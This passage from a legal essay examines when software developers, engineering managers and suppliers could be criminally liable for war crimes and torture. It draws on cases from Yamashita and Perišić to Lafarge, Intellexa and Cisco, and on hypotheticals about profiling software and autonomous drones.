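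The ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a militia leader in eastern Congo, under this rule in 2014. Fighters had attacked the village of Bogoro in February 2003 and killed many of its inhabitants. The judges found that Katanga had made a significant contribution to the crimes, partly by arranging the supply of weapons and ammunition, and that he knew what the attackers intended. They sentenced him to 12 years in prison. They acquitted him of complicity in the fighters' rapes because the prosecution had not proved that rape was part of the common purpose. A supplier must therefore know what kind of crime the group intends, not just have a general impression that its members are brutal.

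In 2011, when ICC judges refused to send the Rwandan rebel official Callixte Mbarushimana to trial, they also warned that this paragraph would cover every landlord, grocer and janitor who served a criminal group unless it required some minimum contribution. They required a significant contribution, which seems to be somewhat less than a substantial one, though nobody has explained the difference precisely.

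### The dispute over specific direction

For a short time, remote suppliers had a much stronger defence. In the Duško Tadić case in 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal's Appeals Chamber contrasted aiding and abetting with membership of a shared criminal plan, and remarked that an aider's acts are "specifically directed" to assist a certain crime. The phrase made little difference for more than a decade, until it determined the outcome of General Momčilo Perišić's case.

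Perišić was the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff from 1993 to 1998. His army supplied the Bosnian Serb army with ammunition, fuel and spare parts, and kept paying many of the officers who served in it. The Bosnian Serb army shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo for years, and in July 1995 it murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In 2011 the trial judges found that Perišić had known about the crimes and that his help had a substantial effect on them, and sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

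The Appeals Chamber acquitted Perišić in February 2013. It held that specific direction was a required element of aiding and abetting, and that judges must examine it explicitly when the helper is far from the crime. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war, which is not in itself a war crime, and its purposes were not exclusively criminal. The evidence showed that Perišić had supplied the army's war effort, but the judges were not satisfied that he had directed any of this help towards its crimes. On this reasoning, a supplier who knew of a customer's atrocities could keep supplying it without being guilty of aiding and abetting them, provided that the customer also did enough lawful fighting.

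Seven months later, the Special Court for Sierra Leone ruled on the appeal of Charles Taylor, whom it had sentenced to 50 years in prison. As a rebel leader and later as president of Liberia, Taylor had sent arms and ammunition to rebels in Sierra Leone who killed, raped and mutilated civilians. His lawyers relied on Perišić, but the appeal judges refused to follow it. They held that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, does not require specific direction. They also held that the requirement that help have a substantial effect on the crime already protected people whose help was only loosely connected with it. They upheld Taylor's sentence.

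The two outcomes might be reconciled on their facts, since the trial judges had found that terrorising civilians was part of how the Sierra Leonean rebels fought, which made ammunition sent to them far more likely to be used in a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal made this unnecessary in January 2014, when a differently composed Appeals Chamber ruled in the case of Nikola Šainović and others. One of the defendants, General Vladimir Lazarević, had commanded troops in Kosovo who took part in expelling Albanian civilians, and he argued that he had not specifically directed his help towards the expulsions. A majority of the judges reviewed the older case law, found that the judges in Perišić had misread it, and unequivocally rejected specific direction as an element of the offence.

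Lazarević was a commander in the field, but in December 2015 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber applied the same rule to distant suppliers. Jovica Stanišić, the head of Serbia's state security service, and Franko Simatović, who worked under him and commanded its special operations unit, had trained and financed paramilitaries in Croatia and Bosnia. The Chamber overturned their acquittals because the trial judges had required specific direction. After a retrial and another appeal, each man received a 15-year sentence in 2023. Perišić stayed free because the tribunal refused to reconsider his case.

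The knowledge standard without specific direction has therefore prevailed in customary law, although the ICC applies its own treaty. The concern behind the Perišić judgment remains, because governments arm allies whose soldiers commit some crimes, and software companies sell the same product to thousands of customers, a few of whom are certain to be criminals. Judges who reject specific direction have to decide those cases by applying the substantial-effect test and requiring strict proof of what the supplier knew. I expect courts to find such cases fairly easy to decide when the product is a spreadsheet and much harder when it is a target-recognition program.

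### Suppliers before national courts

National courts have also tried people further down the supply chain. Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch businessman, ran timber companies in Liberia while Charles Taylor was president. Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and with breaking the UN arms embargo. In 2006 a court in The Hague convicted him only of the embargo offence and sentenced him to eight years. An appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008, but the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a new appeal in 2010.

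In April 2017 the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted Kouwenhoven on both charges and sentenced him to 19 years. It found that he had used his company's ship and a port the company controlled to import weapons for Taylor, and had lent vehicles and men to Taylor's forces. As in Van Anraat's case, it was enough that he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that war crimes would happen, even if he neither wanted them nor was sure of them. This is easier to prove than what either international standard requires. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in December 2018, but by then Kouwenhoven was in South Africa. A magistrate in Cape Town refused to extradite him in 2020, and South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal overturned that refusal in 2021.

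According to Kiefer and Lavite's *An unprecedented verdict* (2026), the French cement company Lafarge paid armed groups, including Islamic State, in 2013 and 2014 to keep its Syrian plant running during the civil war. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company and eight people of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. JusticeInfo's *War and business* puts the payments at 5.6 million euros and quotes the court's finding that Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities". The court sentenced Lafont to six years and sent him to prison at once. His lawyer said he would appeal, according to The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria*.

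The defendants had argued that they knew nothing of the groups' terrorist activities. Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria* describes them as executives and security managers and reports sentences of 18 months to seven years. Financing terrorism is a separate offence in France, so the prosecutors did not have to connect a payment with any particular killing. Legislators could create a similar offence for supplying software, which would spare prosecutors most of the difficulties of accomplice liability.

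A separate French investigation into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity has produced a ruling that matters more to other suppliers. In September 2021 France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice need only know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit such crimes, and that the help facilitates them. The court found that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose was enough, even if the payer's only aim was to stay in business. With that aim, the company might have avoided liability at the ICC under a strict reading of Article 25(3)(c).

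French judges have also investigated sales of surveillance systems. Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system called Eagle, which intercepted internet traffic, and a successor business, Nexa Technologies, sold a similar product to Egypt. Human rights groups complained that both governments used the technology to find opponents, whom they then tortured or made disappear. In June 2021 investigating judges placed Philippe Vannier, the former head of Amesys, under formal investigation for complicity in torture in Libya. They also placed three Nexa executives, Olivier Bohbot, Renaud Roques and Stéphane Salies, under formal investigation for complicity in torture and enforced disappearance in Egypt.

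French judges place suspects under formal investigation when they find serious or consistent evidence against them, but the investigation may end without a trial. At the end of 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal let the Amesys investigation stand but changed the status of the Nexa executives to assisted witness, which falls between witness and suspect. Neither case has produced a conviction that could show other developers what conduct French courts treat as criminal.

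On 26 February 2026 a court in Athens convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the group behind Predator, spyware that takes over a person's phone. The Record lists them as Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder; Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who provided managerial services; Felix Bitzios, a former deputy administrator; and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly bought Predator. According to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026), the offences were unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. The court sentenced each defendant to more than 126 years in prison, but Greek law caps time served for such misdemeanours at eight years.

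All four deny the charges, and the court suspended their sentences until the appeal. It also sent the file back to prosecutors to look for more serious crimes, including espionage, according to the Reuters journalists Maltezou and Souliotis. The appeal trial was still to come on 1 December 2026, according to Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026). Eight victims have sued Intellexa and people they believe are linked to it for a million euros each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

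The Greek case is unusual because the sellers have faced more serious legal consequences than the state. According to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026), the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing in July 2024. In November 2026, the court's prosecutor shelved a new complaint from an intelligence officer, according to Μουστάκα (2026), in *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*. The Athens court could convict without first finding an official guilty because the charges were ordinary offences against phones and data, supported by direct technical evidence. A prosecutor who charged the same people with aiding torture would have had to prove the torture as well.

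None of these prosecutions has led to a conviction for engineering work. Kouwenhoven was a timber executive, Lafarge's defendants managed the company or its security, and the French judges pursued the Amesys and Nexa suspects as people who ran the businesses, whatever technical work they had done. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* calls all four Greek defendants business executives. The programmers at Cytrox, the company that developed Predator, were not on trial. Executives sign contracts and meet customers, so prosecutors can more easily prove what executives knew and could have stopped. An engineer who has read the customer's fault reports may know just as much, but prosecutors would have to get those reports from the company's servers.

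### Cisco and the Chinese police

Engineers' work features much more prominently in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.*, an American civil case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court and was decided in 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned since 1999, sued the network company Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. According to the allegations described in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, Cisco engineers working in the United States designed a system that identified individual Falun Gong users from patterns of internet activity. Engineers in San Jose then allegedly supported, upgraded and expanded it. Chinese officials allegedly used the system to find and arrest believers, and used information about their families to force them to renounce their faith.

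The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. On 23 June 2026 the Court ruled for Cisco on both. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute, which rules out claims for aiding and abetting. Eight agreed that the 1991 Act does not cover people who merely aid torture.

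Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, takes a bleak view of the decision in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. His title is fair as a description of civil suits under these two statutes, but the ruling barely addresses whether Cisco's engineers committed a crime. No court tested the allegations, because the case ended on a motion to dismiss, in which judges assume that the plaintiffs' facts are true. The majority did not decide whether an accomplice must act with purpose or only with knowledge. Sotomayor noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises aiding and abetting.

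The majority's reasoning about silence in a statute also does not carry over to criminal law, because a general federal law punishes aiding and abetting any federal crime. That law has no civil equivalent. Torture abroad is a federal crime if the offender is American or is later found in the United States. In 2008 a Miami jury convicted Charles Taylor's American-born son under the torture statute for acts in Liberia. A prosecutor could in principle use the two laws together to charge an American engineer who helped foreign police torture people, although the case would be novel.

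Some civil rulings are more informative because judges must apply criminal law to decide them. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. To win, it had to show that the makers had aided crimes by gun dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because it was not enough that the makers knew some unidentified dealers broke the law and failed to stop supplying them. The Court contrasted the makers with a drug wholesaler whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. That company had pressed a small-town doctor to buy vast amounts of morphine. A developer with a mass-market product is closer to the gun makers, while Cisco's engineers would be closer to the wholesaler if, as alleged, they built a tool to pick out one persecuted group.

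### Maintaining a profiling program

Suppose a software engineer maintains a program that a foreign interior ministry uses to find members of an armed group. The program combines phone records, travel and religious attendance into a score, and police arrest the people with the highest scores. UN investigators publish a report, with medical evidence, that officers at one detention centre torture most of the people sent there because of their scores. The engineer reads the report. A month later, the ministry complains that the program misses people who change their phones, and he retrains it to identify them.

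The officers commit the torture, so there is a human crime that the developer could have assisted. If the program itself controlled a weapon, a prosecutor would first have to identify a human crime, since a machine can't commit one. The developer's retraining of the program probably has a substantial effect if it puts people on the list whom the police would otherwise have missed. It would matter much less if the ministry already had their names and used the program only to print addresses.

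Under the knowledge standard, the engineer is at serious risk of conviction, because after reading the report he is aware that officers will probably torture some of the people he helps them find. But a credible report is not the same as knowledge. If the company's lawyers show him evidence that the ministry has closed the centre and arrested its commander, and he honestly believes them, the prosecution fails even if the evidence turns out to be forged. The report's contents also matter. Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees a profiling system, knows of its biases and potential for misuse, and may be liable for aiding persecution. Awareness that a tool could be misused seems too little on its own, since almost any police database could be. The engineer is in a worse position because he knows what happened to people on earlier lists.

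At the ICC, the prosecutor would have to begin with the developer's purpose. He wanted the program to work and his employer to keep the contract, and he would have been relieved to hear that the torture had stopped. On the strict reading of Article 25(3)(c), he is not guilty. But the ministry might next ask for a field that shows which relative a detainee is most attached to, "for use in interviews". If he built it, he would struggle to name an innocent purpose for it, and the judges could infer that he meant to make coercion easier.

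Even without the new field, he might be liable under Article 25(3)(d). If the officers at the centre share a plan to torture detainees, he has contributed to their crime by sending them more victims, and he knows from the report what they intend. His indifference is then no defence, provided that his contribution was significant. The prosecutor would struggle if the torturers were a few officers at scattered stations who had each lost their temper, because there would be no common purpose for the engineer to know about. The ICC would also need jurisdiction, which usually requires that the torture took place in a member state or that the accused is a citizen of one. The torture would also have to be part of a war or of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

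The Perišić judges might have acquitted him because the retraining served the ministry's whole counter-terrorism campaign, most of which was lawful. That argument no longer works as a separate defence. He could still use the same facts to dispute his knowledge if the ministry runs two hundred detention centres and the report concerns only one. The ministry's size will not help him if he can see from the program's logs that most of the new names go to that centre.

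## Command responsibility from generals to factory managers

The engineer who retrained the profiling program probably has a manager, who may have read the same report and let him continue. Criminal law seldom punishes people for failing to act, but war crimes courts make an exception for those in charge of others. Under command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Judges first applied this rule to generals, and later to a steel magnate and the director of a tea factory.

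### Yamashita and the crime of inefficiency

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American troops landed on Leyte. Over the following months, his men massacred civilians and prisoners of war. Prosecutors listed 123 sets of crimes, according to the court papers in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*. The first was the killing of more than 25,000 people in Batangas province. Yamashita was charged with failing in his duty to control his troops; nobody accused him of ordering the crimes.

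A commission of five American officers heard 286 witnesses and sentenced Yamashita to hang. It held that a commander may be criminally liable when murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them, but it did not clearly state whether Yamashita had known of the crimes. *World War II Trials* attributes the lasting controversy partly to this "ill-worded opinion", written by officers who were not lawyers.

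In February 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene in General Yamashita's case. The majority held that the law of war obliges a commander to take whatever measures are within his power to control his troops, and left the commission to weigh the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, pointing out that the prosecutors had not even alleged that Yamashita knew of the atrocities. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948), Murphy thought that some element of knowledge would have made the problem entirely different. He also objected that American forces had spent months wrecking Yamashita's communications and were now convicting him of "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". Yamashita's lawyers had also argued that the naval troops who killed civilians in Manila had only recently come under his command and had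 ignored his order to leave the city. The army hanged Yamashita later that month.

Murphy's objection is serious because managing people badly is different from committing murder. Later courts have largely accepted it and now examine both what a superior knew and how much control he actually had.

### The three elements

In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Serb prisoners in a camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards killed, tortured and raped them. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment of November 1998 set out three elements of command responsibility that courts still use. The accused must have been the superior of the people who committed the crimes. He must have known, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit them or had done so. He must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the offenders.

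The first element depends on effective control, which means the real ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A title is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nobody could produce a document appointing Zdravko Mucić as commander of the camp, but he ran it, and the judges convicted him. Zejnil Delalić co-ordinated military operations and supplies in the area and had considerable influence, but the judges acquitted him because they found he had no authority over the guards. The appeal judges agreed, according to the ICTY's press release, *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001).

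A superior has "reason to know" of crimes if available information would put him on notice of them, even if he has not read that information. He has no general duty to look for information that nobody has sent him.

Prosecutors found the third element unexpectedly hard to prove in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 fighters into the Central African Republic to help its president put down a coup attempt. They murdered, raped and looted until they withdrew the following March. Bemba ordered inquiries, and a court martial tried a few soldiers for minor looting. The ICC's trial judges thought these efforts inadequate and insincere, listed what else he could have done, and in 2016 sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

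The Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges must not compare what he did with a list of measures drawn up in hindsight. He may choose the measure that least disrupts his operations if he can reasonably expect it to work. The majority also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that, under the ruling, flaws in a commander's measures count against him only if they were serious, he knew of them and he had the power to correct them. A superior who responds to reports of crimes with a real but incomplete effort therefore has a much better defence than before the ruling.

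### From the army to the factory

Company managers faced similar charges soon after Yamashita. Hermann Röchling owned a steelworks at Völklingen in the Saarland that used thousands of forced labourers during the war. Workers who broke the rules could end up in a punishment camp, where guards abused them. A French military court tried Röchling and several of his managers at Rastatt in 1948. Their crime was permitting the abuse and doing too little to stop it; the court did not find that they had ordered it. The judges rejected the defence that they had not known, holding that a superior has a duty to know what happens in his organisation. After an appeal, Röchling received ten years in prison, partly for plundering industry in occupied countries, and two of the managers received three years each.

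One of the two was Hans Lothar von Gemmingen-Hornberg, the works manager and Röchling's son-in-law. The court believed he had enough authority to obtain better treatment for the workers, even though he did not command the Gestapo. That looks more like influence than control, and later judges have required more. For example, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician who sometimes issued orders to soldiers, had "tremendous influence and power" but lacked effective control, according to an extract published by the Case Matrix Network, an online library of international criminal law.

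Alfred Musema was the director of the Gisovu tea factory in western Rwanda. During the genocide of 1994, he and his employees took part in attacks on Tutsi who had fled to the hills, and in January 2000 the UN's tribunal for Rwanda sentenced him to life in prison. The judges treated him as his employees' superior because he could dismiss them and could stop them from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms in the attacks. They were not satisfied that he controlled the villagers who also joined in, although the villagers regarded him as a man of authority. Because Musema was also personally guilty of genocide, the ruling is better evidence of who counts as a superior than of how courts would treat a director who took no part in the attacks.

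The governments that drafted the Rome Statute in 1998 gave civilian superiors more protection than the Röchling judges had. Under Article 28(a), a military commander is liable if he knew of the crimes or "should have known" about them in the circumstances. Buchan and Tsagourias read this as a negligence test, which obliges commanders to find out what their troops are doing. Under Article 28(b), other superiors are liable only if they knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control, so a company director would not be liable for crimes an employee committed as a weekend member of a militia.

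The practical reason for the difference is that an army trains people to use violence and gives officers close control over them at all hours, which bears directly on war crimes, whereas an office manager supervises people for part of the day and would not usually expect them to commit such crimes. But Article 28(a) also covers a civilian who effectively acts as a military commander, so the distinction depends on function as much as on formal military status.

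### Is a developer the superior of a machine?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can be the superior of an autonomous cyber weapon, a program that chooses and attacks targets in computer networks by itself. The commander can give it orders, limit where and for how long it operates, monitor it, and withdraw or replace it. Soldiers also make their own decisions, yet they are still considered subordinates. The commander controls soldiers through other people and institutions and the weapon through technical means, but on this view both arrangements are organised systems of command.

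Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander who cannot communicate with a weapon may not have effective control over it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, worked inside a network with no internet connection, so its operators could not communicate with it once it was there. Buchan and Tsagourias would not hold a commander responsible if the weapon pursued a goal entirely outside its orders.

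The argument also works only if the machine has committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that committing the forbidden act is enough, and compare the weapon to a mentally ill soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may escape punishment, but a commander who could have stopped him does not.

Very few developers would be liable even under this theory. Programmers in the chain of command support the commander but do not normally decide which targets to attack or when to withdraw the weapon. A programmer outside the chain might share command in exceptional circumstances, for instance if he made the final programming decisions about how the weapon behaved and the commander relied on them without question. Buchan and Tsagourias expressly exclude manufacturers, other developers, junior programmers and the officials who approve weapons for military use.

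Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the analogy between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Commanders can withdraw and replace any weapon, but that does not make a rifle a subordinate. Military training relies on a soldier's common sense and basic morality, which a machine lacks. She also rejects the comparison with a mentally ill soldier, because his condition is an exception, whereas no machine can form a guilty mind.

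Spadaro also argues that a commander cannot punish a weapon or bring it before a court, and so could never perform two of a superior's duties. This point is weaker than the others, because the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2013 judgment on Jadranko Prlić, in another passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, defines effective control as the ability to prevent the crime *or* punish the subordinate. A developer who can disable every copy of a program in a minute has a better chance of preventing harm than most generals.

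Her distinction between people and tools is still the better reading of the law. Article 28 refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and judges have always applied it to relationships between human beings. Coco agrees that control over an algorithm differs in kind from control over a person. Even extensive power over a machine does not make a developer its superior under existing law.

### An engineering manager and her staff

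An engineering manager is in a different position, because her subordinates are people. Spadaro accepts that the superior of a developer or programmer can be liable, provided the subordinate has committed a war crime. Command responsibility covers only international crimes, so it would not apply to the manager of engineers who wrote software for fraud.

Suppose a company supplies an army with software that plans drone attacks and contains a list of hospitals the drones must avoid. An officer tells two of the company's engineers that he wants to kill the patients in one of these hospitals, and they delete it from the list. The drones destroy the hospital that night. The engineers have knowingly helped to commit a war crime. Their manager, a civilian, took no part in it.

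She is probably their superior, because she assigns their work, can suspend their access to the code and can have them dismissed. Musema had roughly the same power over his staff. The crime also concerned the work she was responsible for. A senior engineer whom everyone consults, but who cannot block a change or discipline anyone, is closer to Kordić.

Her knowledge is harder to prove. Suppose the software notifies her whenever somebody edits the list, and she receives three hundred notices a week and reads none. An army officer in charge of the same team might be guilty, since a reasonable commander would have checked who was removing hospitals. The manager would not be guilty under Article 28(b), because a routine notice does not clearly indicate that anyone is planning a massacre. But if a tester forwards her the officer's message, and she reads it and replies that she would rather not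 be involved, then she knows what her staff are helping to do.

Her duty depends on when she finds out. If she reads the message that afternoon, she can put the hospital back on the list and lock the engineers out of the system. A general reminder to follow company policy would not be enough. The ICC's trial judges in Bemba's case distinguished orders meant to prevent particular crimes from routine ones, and his acquittal did not depend on that distinction. If she learns of the deletion only the next morning, she can no longer save the patients, but her position alone still obliges her to report the engineers to the authorities.

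If she restores the list, suspends both engineers and goes to the prosecutor, a court should not convict her for failing to shut down the whole service as well. Bemba's acquittal supports this. A manager who takes over the team a month later is even less likely to be convicted, because the ICC and earlier tribunals have required that a superior had control over the subordinates when they committed the crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias, however, think a successor who learns of past crimes should have to act on them.

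The manager would also escape liability if the engineers had deleted the hospital by mistake, because the engineers would have committed no crime. But Spadaro points out that a weapon's first failure puts everyone on notice. If the engineers learn that their software keeps sending drones to hospitals and go on supplying it unchanged, they may have the state of mind required for a war crime the next time it happens. A superior who knows this may then have to order the system out of service until it is repaired.

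### An offence of failing to supervise

Lawyers have long disputed what a superior is guilty of. Under Article 28, commanders are responsible "for" the crimes of their subordinates, so a careless general may be convicted of murder. In 2005, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held instead, in the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović, that a commander answers for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes, and not as though he had committed them. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this approach because it matches the punishment to the fault. According to Spadaro, most scholars and judges still read the present law as making commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes.

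Germany has made part of command responsibility a separate offence. Under its code of international crimes, a superior who fails to supervise a subordinate properly can go to prison for up to five years, or up to three if the failure was negligent. This applies only if the subordinate committed an international crime that the superior could have foreseen and prevented.

Coco considers a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, which could apply even when AI systems are involved. He warns, however, that this might require significant legal development. A legislature could go further and punish anyone who has the power to stop or correct a dangerous autonomous system and fails to do so. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant had a human subordinate or that anyone else committed a crime.

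That would be a large change for developers. The delivery-van engineer would have a duty to act even if she learned of the defect only after launch. The offence would resemble the responsible-officer rule under which John Park was convicted, but it could carry a long prison sentence and apply outside food and drugs. It should not cover a programmer who wrote the faulty code and then lost access to it, or a company whose customer runs the system on a closed network, unless they could warn somebody. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who cannot reach a malfunctioning cyber weapon might even have to warn the enemy that the weapon is in their network.

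They also list measures that could help define what the duty requires. A commander should make sure the weapon has been tested, restrict where and for how long it operates, supervise it in real time, and withdraw it if a defect can't be corrected immediately. He should not allow automatic software updates that might make the weapon less able to comply with the law. But he does not have to check every line of code or predict everything the weapon might do. A court could apply much the same standard to a head of engineering.

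Spadaro doubts that extending the doctrine to machines is necessary or useful. She fears that it would amount to a negligence rule under which whoever was supposed to be in control would always be liable, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. She also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it unjust to convict commanders for actions of a weapon that they "can neither predict nor punish". Both objections are strong against an offence that punishes every failure of a machine, but much weaker if the prosecutor must prove that the developer knew what the system was doing and had a practical way to stop it. A developer who ignored reports that her drones were attacking ambulances could have predicted the next attack, and she would be guilty of failing to stop the drones, not of murdering the passengers.

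## An autonomous drone in Libya and the programmer's liability for war crimes

Drones that can attack without an operator's approval may already have been used in combat. In March 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating troops (reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to KPBS (2021), an operator can fly it manually or let it operate autonomously. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) quotes the panel's statement that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring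 data connectivity" with an operator.

Because the panel wrote "or", readers cannot tell from the passage which kind of machine made any particular attack. The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Zachary Kallenborn wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a death caused by one would probably be the first known case. The targets were soldiers, and the laws of war generally allow attacks on retreating soldiers unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Even proof that a Kargu-2 had autonomously killed one of Haftar's men would therefore not be proof of a crime.

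Suppose a similar drone, made by an imaginary company, spends an hour searching a Libyan district for military vehicles to attack without human approval. Outside a market town, it mistakes a family's pickup for a gun truck, dives into it and kills everyone inside. The officer who launched it is a few miles away, and the programmer who wrote its recognition software is in another country. The ICC could in principle try either of them, because the UN Security Council referred Libya to it in 2011.

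### Deliberate miscoding

If the programmer deliberately trained the drone to attack family cars, she is about as guilty as if she had shot the passengers herself. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who secretly alters an enemy's training data so that its targeting system mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. He treats the specialist as a direct perpetrator who used the weapon as a tool.

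The Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", even an innocent one. Some lawyers would apply this to a crime committed through a machine, but Coco objects that a machine is not a person. The programmer is a principal on either view if the officer who launches the drone doesn't know what she did, because she has used him much as Saunders used his wife to pass on the poisoned apple.

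Such cases will probably be rare. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, points out that programmers have little to gain from sabotaging a weapon in this way and that their colleagues would probably notice.

The prosecutor must still connect the code with the attack. Bo (2022) explains in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?* that the treaty determines what the code must be connected to. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the crime of attacking civilians requires death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is directing the attack, so a drone diving at the family is enough, even if it misses.

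Bo would hold programmers responsible for risks they could foresee and that fell within their own jobs. A programmer would then be responsible for a badly designed recognition program, but probably not for thousands of training photographs that an outside firm had wrongly labelled without her knowledge, or for rebels changing their tactics after the drone's release. Enemy interference is harder to classify, but it does not necessarily excuse her if she could have expected the enemy to feed the drone false data and could have protected the drone against it.

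### A known error rate

Most programmers will want their drones to attack the right people. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one, and the programmer reads the results and approves the release.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga thought that accepting a risk could be enough. Two years later, other judges rejected that reading in Bemba's case, partly because the negotiators had dropped recklessness and dolus eventualis from earlier drafts. The judges in Lubanga's 2014 appeal used a standard of virtual certainty. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation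 and Accountability* (2025), the judges in Katanga's case also refused to extend liability to people who merely foresaw and accepted a risk.

The Yugoslavia tribunal used a lower standard for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb troops besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges relied on Additional Protocol I, which punishes a person who "wilfully" makes civilians the object of attack. According to the ICRC's commentary, that word covers a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but not one who is merely careless. The judges accepted recklessness as sufficient on this basis in 2003, and the Appeals Chamber agreed in 2006.

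The difference between the two courts therefore comes largely from the wording of their treaties. The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians, so ICC judges have little room to adopt the tribunal's reading of "wilfully". The trial judges' finding that Galić meant his troops to attack civilians also weakens his case as a precedent for punishing risk-takers, because he would have been guilty under Article 30 as well.

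The choice of standard could decide the programmer's case. If the drone's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of civilian vehicles the drone examines. At one error in 200, a flight past twenty civilian vehicles has a 9.5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack. If a fleet examines a thousand civilian vehicles during a campaign, the chance is 99.3 per cent, and the programmer should expect about five mistaken attacks.

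Nobody could say that the drone "will" attack civilians on a given flight, but over a campaign it almost certainly will. The ICC has not decided whether to apply the test to a single flight or the whole campaign. A prosecutor would argue for the campaign, and the defence would reply that every army knows its artillery will kill some civilians in a long war, which does not make each gunner a war criminal. I think the defence would win at this error rate. The ICC's definition of the crime requires that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and a programmer whose drone correctly identifies 199 out of 200 civilian vehicles can credibly say that she was trying to hit soldiers.

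If the drone instead mistakes 30 in every 100 civilian vehicles for targets, a single flight past twenty of them has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack. A programmer who knows this, and knows that the buyer will fly the drone over town traffic, is aware that it will attack civilians on its first flight. The prosecutor no longer has to combine the risk from every flight in a campaign. The standard "will occur in the ordinary course of events" should start to be met at roughly this probability, though no court has set a percentage. According to Coco, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) says that a court could infer intent if the user was "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result.

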